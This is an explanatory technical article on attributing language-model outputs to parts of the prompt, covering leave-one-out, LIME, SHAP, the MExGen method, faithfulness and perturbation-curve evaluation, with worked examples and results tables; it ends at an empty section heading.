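# Explaining why a language model produced an output: multi-level and contrastive methods, and whether their explanations are faithful

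## What does it mean to explain why a language model wrote something?

A language model is a computer program that continues text. People use language models to summarise documents, answer questions about them and help with decisions, and they often want to know why a model gave a particular response. For example, they may want to know which passage of a contract led to a sentence in the summary, or whether an answer is based on the supplied document at all. Researchers who develop methods for answering such questions call their field interpretability or explainability. The explanations discussed here are local, meaning that each covers one response to one prompt (the text that the model receives) and may not hold for the model's behaviour on other prompts.

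Suppose a prompt contains a library's notices, including the sentence "On Fridays the library closes at six", and ends by asking when the library closes on Friday. The model responds "At six". It may have used the notice, but it might also have given the same answer without it, because six is a common closing time and this library's hours may have been in the training data. Finding out whether the notice made a difference requires looking at how the response depends on the prompt, and that takes a little knowledge of how the model produces a response.

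### How a model produces text

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It predicts the next token from all the text so far, appends that token and predicts again, until it produces a special end-of-sequence token or reaches a length limit (*From Tokens To Agents*, 2026).

At each step the model computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A logit can be any real number. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one:

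$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and $\tau$ is the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution. If a vocabulary has three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at a temperature of 1 are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At a temperature of 0.5, the first token's probability rises to about 0.87 and the last token's falls to about 0.02.

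The program still has to pick one token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable one, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities, sometimes after discarding unlikely candidates. Greedy decoding gives the same response every time, but, as *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, it maximises the probability of the next token only and can miss the most probable sequence. With sampling, if each step has a 3% chance of producing an implausible token, a 500-token response will almost certainly contain at least one, and every later token is predicted from text that includes it.

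Sampling also limits what any explanation can achieve. The prompt accounts for the tokens' probabilities, but not for why sampling picked the token with probability 0.24 instead of the one with 0.67. Experimenters often avoid this problem by using greedy decoding, as Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025) did when they called the larger models in their tests for *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*.

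The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the prompt $x$ and the earlier tokens in place:

$$p(y_1,\dots,y_\ell \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{\ell} p(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Products of many small numbers are awkward to work with, so researchers take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 has probability 0.36 and log probability −1.02 (using natural logarithms). Longer responses get lower values because they contain more factors below one. Monteiro Paes and colleagues therefore divide the log probability by the number of tokens, which gives −0.34 here. This average will be useful below as a single measure of how strongly a prompt favours a given text.

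### Why a text is harder to explain than a label

The best-known explanation methods were developed for classifiers, programs that sort an input into one of a few classes. A spam filter, for example, outputs one probability of spam, and a researcher can measure how it changes when the email is edited. Generated text has no such number, so the researcher has to supply a scalarizer, a function that turns the text into one number. The researcher can then measure how that number changes under perturbation, a deliberate edit to the prompt such as deleting a sentence. With access to the model's probabilities, the researcher can compute how probable the original response is given the edited prompt. Many commercial services return only text, so the researcher has to generate a new response from the edited prompt and measure how similar it is to the original.

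The choice of number affects the explanation, even for a single token. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) scored the prompt tokens of 120 short factual questions by their effect on the generated token's logit, probability and log probability. The experiment used a small open model, OLMoE-1B-7B, and computed the scores from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in the input. The three rankings of prompt tokens agreed only moderately, with rank correlations between 0.47 and 0.62, where 1 means identical order. They differed because the logit concerns only the generated token, whereas the probability and log probability also depend on the logits of all competing tokens.

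Explanation is also difficult because each token a model generates becomes an input for the tokens after it. Nguyen gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The words "Le chien est" explain why an adjective is likely to come next, and the English word "black" explains why that adjective is "noir". In the experiment with OLMoE, the model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the total attribution, the user's question 25%, the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) 10%, and formatting tokens the rest. Nguyen coins the term "self-attribution fallacy" for the mistake of reading such a result as an account of the prompt and concluding that the question hardly mattered. Holding the generated tokens fixed and scoring only the prompt tokens changed their ranking as well as the totals.

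The size of the vocabulary also makes an output harder to explain. Yin and Neubig (2022) observed in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* that a model choosing among tens of thousands of tokens determines several features at once, such as part of speech, number, tense and meaning, and that one set of scores lumps together the evidence for all of them.

A prompt may also hold a whole report, and a separate score for each of its ten thousand words would be unreadable even if it were correct. Computing the scores means running the model again on many edited prompts, which takes time or money. The original experiments with LIME, a method described below, used 5,000 edited inputs to explain one prediction of a random forest, a simple kind of classifier, and that took under three seconds on a laptop. Five thousand calls to a large language model, each with a long document,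 would take far more time or money. Monteiro Paes and colleagues designed their method, MExGen, around this constraint.

### Four answers to the same question

Someone who asks why the model responded "At six" may want any of several things.

One kind of explanation, input attribution, scores each part of the prompt by how much it mattered to the output. These parts are called units, and they may be paragraphs, sentences, phrases or words. In the library example, a good attribution would give the Friday notice a high score and the notice about lost umbrellas a score near zero.

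The questioner may instead be asking why the model wrote six rather than eight. If the library closes at eight on every other day, the word "Friday" explains that choice, although it does little to explain why the response contains a time of day at all. Yin and Neubig give an example from the 2019 model GPT-2, which continued "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Without an alternative, scores for how much each input word contributed to "barking" usually peak on the last word, "from", which needs a verb in "-ing" after it. The explanation shifts to "dog" when the question is why the model wrote "barking" rather than "crying", and to "stop" when the alternative is "walking".

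The easiest method is to ask the model why it wrote the response. It will produce a fluent explanation, perhaps that it relied on the notice about Friday hours. But this explanation is more text generated by the same loop as the response, and nothing in that loop guarantees that it matches whatever produced "At six", so we have to check whether it does.

Finally, a researcher with access to the model's internals can try to describe the computation between prompt and response. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) describes such analysis as often requiring too much computation to run while a model is in use. But it might reveal that two models process the Friday notice differently, even when scores on the prompt show that both depend on it to the same degree.

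### Three ways to score the parts of a prompt

We write $N$ for the full set of $d$ units in a prompt, and $v(S)$ for the scalarized output when the prompt contains only the units in a subset $S$. In the library example, $v(S)$ could be the probability of "At six" with some of the notices deleted.

The simplest score is leave-one-out. Delete one unit, keep everything else and record how far the number falls:

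$$\text{LOO}_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

This takes one run of the model per unit, plus one for the full prompt.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced for classifiers, deletes units in many random combinations. It then fits a linear surrogate, a simple additive formula that imitates the model in the neighbourhood of the original input. Let $z_i$ be 1 if unit $i$ is present and 0 if not. The surrogate is

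$$g(z) = w_0 + w_1 z_1 + \dots + w_d z_d$$

and LIME chooses the weights to minimise

$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\bigl(v(z) - g(z)\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

where $v(z)$ is the model's output for the units that $z$ marks as present. The factor $\pi(z)$ makes edited inputs count for more when they resemble the original, and $\Omega$ is a penalty that keeps the formula short, for example by allowing only ten non-zero weights. Each unit's fitted weight $w_i$ is its score.

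In one of the original experiments, Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism and was right on 94% of unseen posts. For the post they examined, LIME gave high weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are parts of the message header and have no bearing on religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The scores revealed a problem that could not be seen from the accuracy figure. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model behaves in a strongly non-linear way even close to the original input, no linear formula will describe it well. The size of the fitting error gives some indication of when this happens.

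SHAP borrows from game theory. The Shapley value divides the winnings of a team among its players, and Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied it to the parts of an input. Imagine adding the units to an empty prompt one at a time in random order. The Shapley value of a unit is the average change in the output at the moment of its arrival, over all possible orders:

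$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the units in $S$ arrive before unit $i$. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations that give each feature an additive score, only this one has all three of these properties: the scores and a baseline add up to the model's output; a feature missing from the input gets a score of zero; and a feature's score does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination.

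A prompt of 20 sentences has about a million subsets, and one of 40 has about a trillion, so researchers have to approximate for any prompt of realistic length. "Absent" can also be defined in different ways. Lundberg and Lee average the output over the values that a missing feature might have taken. Monteiro Paes and colleagues drop the words from the prompt, which is easier but can leave the model with a text that reads oddly.

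### Two sentences that state the same fact

Suppose the library's notices contain the original sentence, A, and a second sentence, B, which reads "Friday closing time: 6 p.m." For simplicity, assume the model responds "At six" with probability 1 if at least one sentence is present and with probability 0 if both are removed. Then $v(\emptyset) = 0$, while $v(\{A\})$, $v(\{B\})$ and $v(\{A,B\})$ all equal 1.

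Leave-one-out gives A a score of $1 - 1 = 0$, because B still supplies the fact when A is missing. B scores 0 for the same reason. The Shapley value averages A's contribution over the two orders in which A and B can be added. A raises the output from 0 to 1 if it is added first and changes nothing if it is added second, so its score is $\tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac12 \cdot 0 = \tfrac12$. B also scores $\tfrac12$.

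LIME can give either answer, depending on which deletions it samples. If the sample contains only the full prompt and the two prompts with one sentence missing, the model's output doesn't change and the fitted weights are 0 and 0. If the sample also includes the prompt without either sentence, and all four cases count equally, the weights are ½ and ½. Ribeiro and colleagues had chosen LIME's weighting by rule of thumb, and Lundberg and Lee later worked out the weighting $\pi$ under which its regression always returns the Shapley values.

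All of these numbers are correct. The zero means that the response would not have changed if that sentence alone had been missing. The half is the sentence's share of the difference between having all the units and having none. An editor who wants to know whether B can safely be cut needs the zero. But the zeros would badly mislead someone checking whether the response has any support in the prompt, because two irrelevant sentences would also both score zero. For that check, the Shapley values at least add up to the sentences' combined effect.

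They conceal something too, though. Compare the duplicated fact with two other ways in which a pair of sentences could raise the output from 0 to 1:

| How the two sentences work | Leave-one-out, each | Shapley value, each |
|---|---|---|
| Either one suffices | 0 | ½ |
| Each adds half | ½ | ½ |
| Both are necessary | 1 | ½ |

The Shapley value is the same in every row. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) proves a similar result for two identical models, which each receive positive credit with no sign that either is redundant. Leave-one-out scores differ between rows, but they add up to the total effect only in the middle row. Finding out that the sentences are duplicates requires deleting them together as well as separately.

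Sengupta and colleagues think that duplicates should not share credit. In their example, a stranger asks the way to a café. Person A says to turn left, B repeats it, C says to turn right, and the stranger turns left. Crediting both A and B would suggest two independent sources when there was only one piece of information. In an audit, that could make an instruction that was planted and then repeated look well supported. Their score, RISE, measures what a unit adds about the output once all the other units are known. The worry about double credit is reasonable, but RISE does not quite match the café story, where A deserves the credit and B almost none. The paper proves that RISE gives a unit and its exact copy both a score of zero, as leave-one-out does. It also states that adding a redundant unit leaves the original units' scores unchanged, which contradicts the proof when the added unit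 is an exact copy of one that mattered.

This probably comes up quite often. Many systems fetch several documents to answer one query and paste them all into the prompt, and *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes that documents collected for the same query tend to overlap. With real duplicates, unlike A and B, a second statement of a fact may raise the model's probability a little further, in which case leave-one-out gives small numbers instead of exact zeros.

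### Faithful and plausible explanations

All of this assumes that an explanation should track what the output depended on. People also want explanations to make sense to them, which is a separate requirement. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) made the distinction that most later work follows. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. Deleting parts of a prompt can't fully show that process, so for scores on a prompt, a more workable definition of faithfulness is how well the explanation reflects what the output depended on.

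An explanation can be plausible or faithful without being both. The header words in the newsgroup example were useful precisely because they made an implausible explanation. A plausible but unfaithful explanation is dangerous. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a sensible-looking explanation unrelated to how the program reached the prediction.

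They therefore argue that asking people to rate explanations cannot establish faithfulness, because raters who knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Showing that people perform better with the explanation is not enough either. Suppose a system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when content words are highlighted, and would make better decisions, even though every highlight is a false account of how the model worked.

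Jacovi and Goldberg also found that researchers who tested for faithfulness relied, mostly without saying so, on one or more of three assumptions: that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way, that a model treats similar inputs alike only if it reasons about them similarly, and that some parts of an input matter more than others and contribute independently. They did not endorse these assumptions. The duplicated library notice is a counterexample to independence, because A's contribution depends entirely on whether B is present.

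They concluded that faithfulness should be a matter of degree. An explanation simplifies the model, so it loses information and will disagree with the model on some input. If one counterexample is enough to call a method unfaithful, every method will fail and the verdict will be uninformative. They proposed asking how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs, and whether that is enough for the intended use. This seems right, and it means the field needs measurements that return a number, not just a pass or a fail.

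### The perturbation curve

The most common measurement of this sort deletes units in the order of their claimed importance. If the scores are faithful, deleting the top-ranked units should change the output a great deal, and early. Monteiro Paes and colleagues plot the fraction of the prompt's tokens deleted so far against the fall in the scalarized output. The result is a perturbation curve. The area under it, AUPC, sums it up in one figure, and higher is better. (Some other papers plot the output itself instead of its fall, and then lower is better.)

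Suppose that three units of equal length, P, Q and R, don't interact, and that deleting P, Q or R alone lowers the output by 0.6, 0.3 or 0.1 respectively. One explanation ranks them P, Q, R, and another gets the order backwards.

| Fraction deleted | Fall, order P, Q, R | Fall, order R, Q, P |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 2/3 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The area under each curve is the sum of the strips formed by joining its points with straight lines. Each strip has width 1/3 and a height equal to the average of the curve's values at its two ends. For the correct order the area is $\tfrac13(0.3 + 0.75 + 0.95) \approx 0.67$. For the reversed order it is $\tfrac13(0.05 + 0.25 + 0.7) \approx 0.33$. Both curves end at the same point, because everything has been removed by then, so the areas differ only because one curve rises earlier. That is one reason to stop early.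 Monteiro Paes and colleagues compute the area only up to the first 20% of tokens.

An area means little by itself because it depends on the model, the prompt and the scalarizer. It should be compared with the area for another method on the same prompts, or for deletion in random order, which averages 0.5 in this example. Nguyen made the comparison with random orders for OLMoE and found that deletion in the order of the scores did better on 91% of the generated tokens. The same scores failed an exact requirement of the method behind them, that they add up to the change in output they are supposed to account for. Rejecting them for that failure would have meant discarding real information about what mattered.

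The curve uses only the order of the scores, not their size, and it has the same problem with duplicates. If we add an irrelevant sentence C to sentences A and B from the library, all of equal length, the Shapley values put C last, so A and B are deleted first. The curve stays flat after the first deletion and jumps to 1 after the second, giving an area of 0.5. Leave-one-out gives all three sentences a score of zero, so their order is random. Whenever C does not come last, the area drops to 0.17. The Shapley ranking therefore does better on this test, provided that the test deletes both copies. If it stops after one sentence, every order scores zero. Critics' more basic objection to deletion tests is that a prompt with text removed may be unlike anything the model normally receives.

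## How can an output be traced to parts of a long prompt, from coarse to fine?

Input attribution can work from coarse to fine. A multi-level explanation first scores large units of the prompt, such as paragraphs or sentences, then splits only the most important ones into smaller units and scores those. This gives the reader detail about the parts that matter most, with far fewer model runs than scoring every word separately would require.

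Researchers first built layered explanations for classifiers. ACD (agglomerative contextual decomposition; Singh, Murdoch and Yu, 2019) works from the bottom up, joining words into larger and larger groups, while HEDGE (Chen, Zheng and Ji, 2020) works from the top down, repeatedly dividing the text. Monteiro Paes and colleagues consider dividing more practical for long texts. But HEDGE measures importance by how clearly the predicted class outscores the others, and generated text has no classes.

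The MExGen method applies the top-down idea to generated text. It cuts the prompt into units, runs the model on versions of the prompt with some units missing, and turns each response into a number with a scalarizer. It uses these numbers to score each unit, then splits the highest-scoring units and repeats the process.

In one example, a model reads two sentences about Beyoncé and answers a question about her birthplace with "She was born and raised in Houston". MExGen keeps the first sentence whole and splits the second into pieces such as "Born", "raised" and "in Houston". When the model sees only the first sentence, it responds that the answer is not in the context, and the scalarizer returns 0.01. When only the last piece, about her rise to fame, is removed, the response stays the same and scores 1.0. Without "and raised", the model writes "She was born in Houston", which scores 0.4.

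### Cutting up the prompt and deleting pieces

If the prompt contains separate documents or paragraphs, these can serve as the largest units, followed by sentences, phrases and words. Monteiro Paes and colleagues identified sentences and words with spaCy, an open-source language-processing library, and wrote their own procedure for phrases. It uses a dependency tree, which links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on grammatically. Starting from the sentence's main word, the procedure turns every branch of up to ten words into a phrase and divides longer branches in the same way. A second pass rejoins fragments, such as a preposition and the noun after it.

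Users can exclude parts of the prompt from scoring. In the experiments, the excluded parts were punctuation, formatting tokens, system prompts and, for question answering, the question itself. This makes sense when someone wants to know which passage of a document led to a response, but the explanation cannot reveal an instruction in the system prompt that determined the response.

MExGen perturbs a unit by deleting it. In its tests, masking words and having BERT, an older language model, fill the gaps with words that fit the sentence gave no measurable benefit over a fixed replacement such as an empty string. By contrast, *LIME-LLM* (2026) has a language model write one fluent replacement text for each pattern of deletions, and it outperformed ordinary LIME by 34% to 135% in ROC-AUC, a measure of how well scores separate two groups. But its replacements are designed to preserve or change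 a label, so it is unclear whether the gain would carry over to generated text.

### Turning a response into a number

When the model's probabilities are available, MExGen uses the average log probability of the original response. Let $y^o$ be that response, with $\ell$ tokens, and $x$ an edited prompt. The scalarizer is

$$S(x; y^o, f) = \frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{t=1}^{\ell} \log p\left(y^o_t \mid y^o_{<t}, x; f\right)$$

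where $f$ is the model and $y^o_{<t}$ stands for the tokens of the original response before position $t$. Suppose the library model gives "At" a probability of 0.9 and "six" 0.8 when it has all the notices, and 0.6 and 0.2 when the Friday notice is missing. The averages are −0.16 and −1.06, so deleting the notice lowers the number by 0.90. Most of the fall comes from "six".

The model generates no new text during this calculation, because the original response stays in place. Nguyen describes this as a separate setting in which the method explains the whole generated text, scores only the prompt, and keeps the earlier generated tokens fixed. Because these tokens stay fixed, if a summary mentions a name twice, the second mention may remain probable after the name is removed from the prompt, since the model can copy it from the first mention.

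The calculation also needs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A service that returns only the most probable tokens may omit the token that a deletion has made improbable.

When the model's probabilities are unavailable, MExGen has the model write a new response $y$ to each edited prompt and compares $y$ with the original response $y^o$. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested several ways of comparing them.

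Embedding similarity uses a small model to convert each text into a list of numbers, then measures the angle between the two lists. BERTScore pairs tokens in one text with similar tokens in the other and combines the quality of the matches. BARTScore computes the probability of $y^o$ under a second language model given $y$ as input. It uses the formula above, with $y$ in place of the prompt and the second model in place of $f$. SUMM is almost the same as BARTScore, and the researchers included it to reproduce how the SHAP software library handles models that return only text.

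The entailment scalarizer uses a model trained to judge whether one text follows from another. It takes the geometric mean of the probability that $y$ follows from $y^o$ and the probability that $y^o$ follows from $y$, then converts it to log-odds. If the new response contains everything in the original and adds a claim, the two probabilities might be 0.4 and 0.9. Their geometric mean is $\sqrt{0.4 \times 0.9} = 0.6$, and the log-odds are $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$.

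Text-only scalarizers can miss changes that matter. With greedy decoding, a deletion may cut the probability of "six" from 0.8 to 0.5 without changing the text, so none of them would detect the drop. When the text does change, the embeddings of "At six" and "At eight" may still be very similar, although "At eight" would send a visitor to the library at the wrong time. The entailment scalarizer should be better at detecting that difference.

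To see how much the choice matters, Monteiro Paes and colleagues computed scores with every scalarizer and compared the resulting rankings of units. In two separate tests, they explained summaries that DistilBART (306 million parameters) wrote of news articles from the XSUM dataset, and answers that Flan-T5-Large (770 million parameters) gave to questions about Wikipedia paragraphs from the SQuAD dataset. The table gives each text-only scalarizer's rank correlation with the log-probability scalarizer.

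| Scalarizer | DistilBART, XSUM | Flan-T5-Large, SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| BERTScore | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Entailment | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| SUMM | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| BARTScore | 0.43 | 0.46 |

The text-only scalarizers agree with one another much better than this. BERTScore and embedding similarity correlate at 0.91 on XSUM and 0.88 on SQuAD, and BARTScore and SUMM at 0.95 and 0.89. The agreement between BARTScore and SUMM is unsurprising, because both used DistilBART as their second model. DistilBART was also the model being explained on XSUM, yet these two scalarizers were the furthest from its log probabilities there.

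Rankings based on log probability also held up best when the researchers tested them with other scalarizers, so they recommend using log probability where it is available. Among the scalarizers that need only text, BERTScore came closest to log probability on XSUM. Their correlation was still a modest 0.58, so switching to text-only access is likely to change the ranking of the units noticeably.

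### Scoring without thousands of queries

The simplest way to score units in MExGen is leave-one-out. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also adapted LIME and SHAP so that the number of queries (runs of the model) grows only in proportion to the number of units.

C-LIME, the adaptation of LIME, fits the same kind of additive formula but generates its edited prompts differently. LIME uses thousands of them by default, however short the text is, and may delete any number of units at once. C-LIME uses five or ten edited prompts per unit, so 30 sentences at ten each require 300 queries. It also deletes at most two or three units at a time. Each edited prompt therefore closely resembles the original, which suits a formula meant to describe the model's behaviour only on similar prompts.

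C-LIME also weights prompts differently from LIME. It assigns the same total weight to each number of deletions, from zero to the maximum, and divides that weight equally among the prompts with that many deletions. The unedited prompt therefore has the same weight as the combined weight of all prompts with one unit deleted.

L-SHAP, which Jianbo Chen and colleagues published in 2019, saves queries by looking only at a unit's neighbours. The exact Shapley value requires every combination of the other units. L-SHAP considers the $M$ units on either side, and MExGen's version deletes no more than $K$ of them along with the unit of interest. If $\mathcal{N}$ is the set of neighbours of unit $s$, and $x^{(A)}$ is the prompt without the units in $A$, the score is

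$$\xi_s = \frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{\substack{A \subseteq \mathcal{N}\\ |A| \le K}} \binom{|\mathcal{N}|}{|A|}^{-1}\left[S\left(x^{(A)}\right) - S\left(x^{(A\cup\{s\})}\right)\right]$$

Each bracketed term is how much the output falls when $s$ is removed from a prompt that already lacks the units in $A$. The formula averages these decreases over sets $A$ of the same size, then averages the results across sizes.

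With $M = 2$ and $K = 2$, the settings for the smaller models, a unit has four neighbours, and there are 11 ways to delete up to two of them. Each is run with and without $s$, which makes 22 prompts per unit. Neighbouring units share most of these prompts, so counting each prompt once leaves about nine per unit, close to C-LIME's ten. A text of 30 sentences then needs about 270 queries, compared with about a billion for exact Shapley values.

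### Choosing what to split

After the first round, MExGen rescales the scores so that the highest becomes 1 and the lowest −1:

$$\psi_s = 2\,\frac{\xi_s - \min \xi}{\max \xi - \min \xi} - 1$$

It then splits a unit if $\psi_s$ reaches a threshold $\phi$ and the unit is among the $k$ highest. Take four sentences with a threshold of 0 and $k = 2$:

| Sentence | Score | Rescaled score | Split? |
|---|---|---|---|
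| 1 | 0.90 | 1 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.10 | −0.88 | No |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.06 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.05 | −1 | No |

The third sentence only just qualifies. In the DistilBART experiments, the threshold was usually ⅓ and $k$ was 3. With those settings, MExGen would split only the first sentence. In the summarisation experiments with larger models, the researchers dropped the threshold and split the top quarter of the sentences. For SQuAD's short paragraphs, they split one sentence.

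Rescaling makes the rule relative, so the top unit gets a 1 even if its original score is tiny. MExGen will therefore split something even when the response doesn't depend on the prompt. Scores of 0.0090, 0.0010, 0.0050 and 0.0005 lead to the same decisions as those in the table. Checking whether the document supports a response requires the original scores.

MExGen can also overlook sentences with negative scores. A sentence gets a negative score if deleting it makes the response more probable, as might happen with a notice that the library stays open until eight on Fridays in summer. Suppose four sentences have scores of 0.4, 0, 0 and −0.4, which are rescaled to 1, 0, 0 and −1. With a threshold of 0 and $k = 2$, MExGen would split the first sentence and one of the two that made no difference, but not the one that made the response less probable. MExGen does allow a user who cares about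 opposing evidence to select that sentence by hand.

Refinement can save many queries. For a document of 30 sentences with 20 words each, at ten queries per unit, scoring all 600 words takes 6,000 queries. MExGen first scores the 30 sentences with 300 queries. If it then splits two of them into words, the second round has 28 whole sentences and 40 words. Scoring these 68 units takes 680 queries, which brings the total to 980. Splitting eight sentences would raise the total to 2,120, about a third of the queries needed to score every word. For the larger models, Monteiro Paes and colleagues reduced the number further by using only leave-one-out in the first round, which takes one query per sentence.

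To avoid making ten queries per unit, Picov and Goru (2026), in *RoPE-LIME*, use fewer edited prompts and run them on a small open model, which computes the probability of the closed model's response. On 99 questions with 9 to 11 sentences each, their scores were better than leave-one-out at identifying the sentences that human annotators had labelled as supporting facts (an F1 score of 0.46 against 0.27, where 1 is perfect). The comparison used the best of several settings for each group of questions. More importantly, it doesn't show what the closed model's response depended on, because the labels mark which sentences support the right answer and the scores describe the small model.

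### When the same fact appears twice

Splitting only the top units saves queries, but it assumes that every important word is in a sentence with a high score. This assumption can be false when the document repeats a fact. Suppose sentences 3 and 20 both give the library's Friday closing time. The model responds "At six" with probability 1 if either sentence is present and 0 if both are gone. L-SHAP with $M = 2$ never deletes the two together, because they are too far apart. Every bracket in the formula for sentence 3 compares two prompts that still contain sentence 20, so every bracket is zero and sentence 3 gets a score of zero. Sentence 20 also gets zero, for the same reason.

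MExGen will then probably split neither. If deleting the umbrella notice happens to change the number by 0.02, its rescaled score is 1, and the user receives detailed scores for the words "umbrella" and "reception". Leave-one-out fails in the same way at any distance.

C-LIME has no window, but it rarely deletes both copies. Only 28 of the 4,060 ways to choose three sentences out of 30 include both sentence 3 and sentence 20. Even if all 300 edited prompts lacked three sentences, about two of them would lack both copies, which is too few to raise either score much above zero.

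If the two sentences were next to each other, L-SHAP would give them nonzero scores. Deleting sentence 3 makes no difference when nothing else is missing. It makes a difference of 1 in one of the four cases where one neighbour is already missing, and in three of the six cases where two are. The score is the average of 0, ¼ and ½, which is ¼. This is half the exact Shapley value, but high enough for both sentences to be split. In a long document, however, a fact and its copy are more likely to be pages apart, for instance in a summary at the front and a table at the back.

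Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured how often this happens in long PDF documents, such as financial filings and research reports. They used questions for which an existing benchmark had recorded where the answer is. In 19.5% of the 154 usable test questions, a fact needed for the answer also appeared elsewhere with the same value. In financial reports, the share was about half. The language model Claude made these annotations. Two human reviewers checked a sample and concluded that it had missed some copies, so the true rate may be higher.

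Yuan and colleagues then masked the recorded location in documents with copies of the fact. GPT-6.1 Sol, the most recent of the four models they tested, still gave the right answer to 94% of the 32 questions it had answered correctly before. When they also masked every known copy, it gave the right answer to only 53%. Across the four models, between 41% and 56% of the correct answers stayed correct when only the recorded location was masked but not when the copies were masked too. In these cases, deleting one location at a time would have made the location seem irrelevant, although the answer depended on the fact. The samples are small, with 25 to 32 questions per model, and the study did not test MExGen. But leave-one-out makes the same kind of single deletion that failed here, and the MExGen experiments with larger models used leave-one-out to choose sentences.

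The result also shows that a model can answer a question correctly after the recorded location is masked, even when the key fact appears nowhere else in the document. GPT-6.1 Sol did so for a third of such questions. It may have inferred those answers from other parts of the document or known them from training.

### How MExGen compared with other methods

Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested MExGen mainly against PartitionSHAP, a method in the SHAP library. PartitionSHAP divides the prompt into spans of tokens without regard to grammar, and computes separate scores for each token of the response. The researchers summed these scores to explain the response as a whole. They gave PartitionSHAP at least as many queries as MExGen.

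The tests covered summaries of articles from XSUM and CNN/DM (news stories from CNN and the Daily Mail) and answers to SQuAD questions. The models were DistilBART, Flan-T5-Large, Flan-UL2 (20 billion parameters) and Llama-3-8B-Instruct (8 billion), all from 2024 or earlier. For each dataset, the researchers used 1,000 examples for DistilBART and for SQuAD, and 500 for the other summarisation tests.

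The table shows the area under the perturbation curve (AUPC) over the first 20% of deleted tokens, where higher is better. Figures are comparable only within a row. The scalarizer was log probability for DistilBART and Flan-T5-Large, and SUMM for the two larger models.

| Dataset | Model | PartitionSHAP | Leave-one-out | C-LIME | L-SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM | DistilBART | 9.4 | 13.1 | 13.6 | 13.8 |
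| XSUM | Flan-UL2 | 13.7 | 16.7 | 17.2 | 17.4 |
| XSUM | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 20.2 | 22.1 | 22.4 | 22.2 |
| CNN/DM | DistilBART | 9.7 | 13.2 | 13.5 | 14.7 |
| CNN/DM | Flan-UL2 | 33.2 | 32.1 | 32.1 | 32.0 |
| CNN/DM | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.1 | 26.1 | 26.4 | 26.3 |
| SQuAD | Flan-T5-Large | 58.8 | 60.2 | 62.7 | 61.1 |
| SQuAD | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 38.5 | 54.9 | 56.4 | 57.0 |

MExGen did better in seven of the eight tests, whichever way it computed its scores. The exception was Flan-UL2 on CNN/DM, where PartitionSHAP reached 33.2 and MExGen at most 32.1. But MExGen's curves were still higher there for the first 5% of deleted tokens. The researchers suggest that PartitionSHAP catches up later because it deletes larger groups of units while computing its scores, which lets it find groups that change the response greatly when removed together. This fits with the problem of duplicates, where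 small deletions also show no effect.

C-LIME and L-SHAP beat the simpler leave-one-out method in most rows, but usually by only a few per cent, while leave-one-out beats PartitionSHAP by 30% or more in three of the tests. Most of MExGen's advantage therefore seems to come from something its three versions share, probably the use of units that follow sentence and phrase boundaries. For the larger models, all three versions also use leave-one-out in the first round to pick which sentences to split, so those rows compare only their finer scores.

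The comparison with CaptumLIME, the version of LIME in the Captum software library, is better evidence about the scoring itself, because both methods used the same units and number of queries. C-LIME's curve was clearly higher. The researchers could run this comparison only for DistilBART on XSUM, because CaptumLIME needs log probabilities and did not support Flan-T5-Large.

In all these tests, the same scalarizer was used to compute MExGen's scores and to evaluate them, which helps any method. Monteiro Paes and colleagues chose the evaluation scalarizers to match what PartitionSHAP and CaptumLIME explain, so these methods shared the benefit. They also tested C-LIME with a different scalarizer from the one used for evaluation, and it could still beat PartitionSHAP. This is good evidence for C-LIME where its scores came from BERTScore and were evaluated with log probability. For Llama-3 on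 CNN/DM, they paired BARTScore with SUMM, but these agree so closely that they are hardly a mismatch.

A separate comparison, with rankings that models gave of their own inputs, also favoured MExGen.

### What people thought of the explanations

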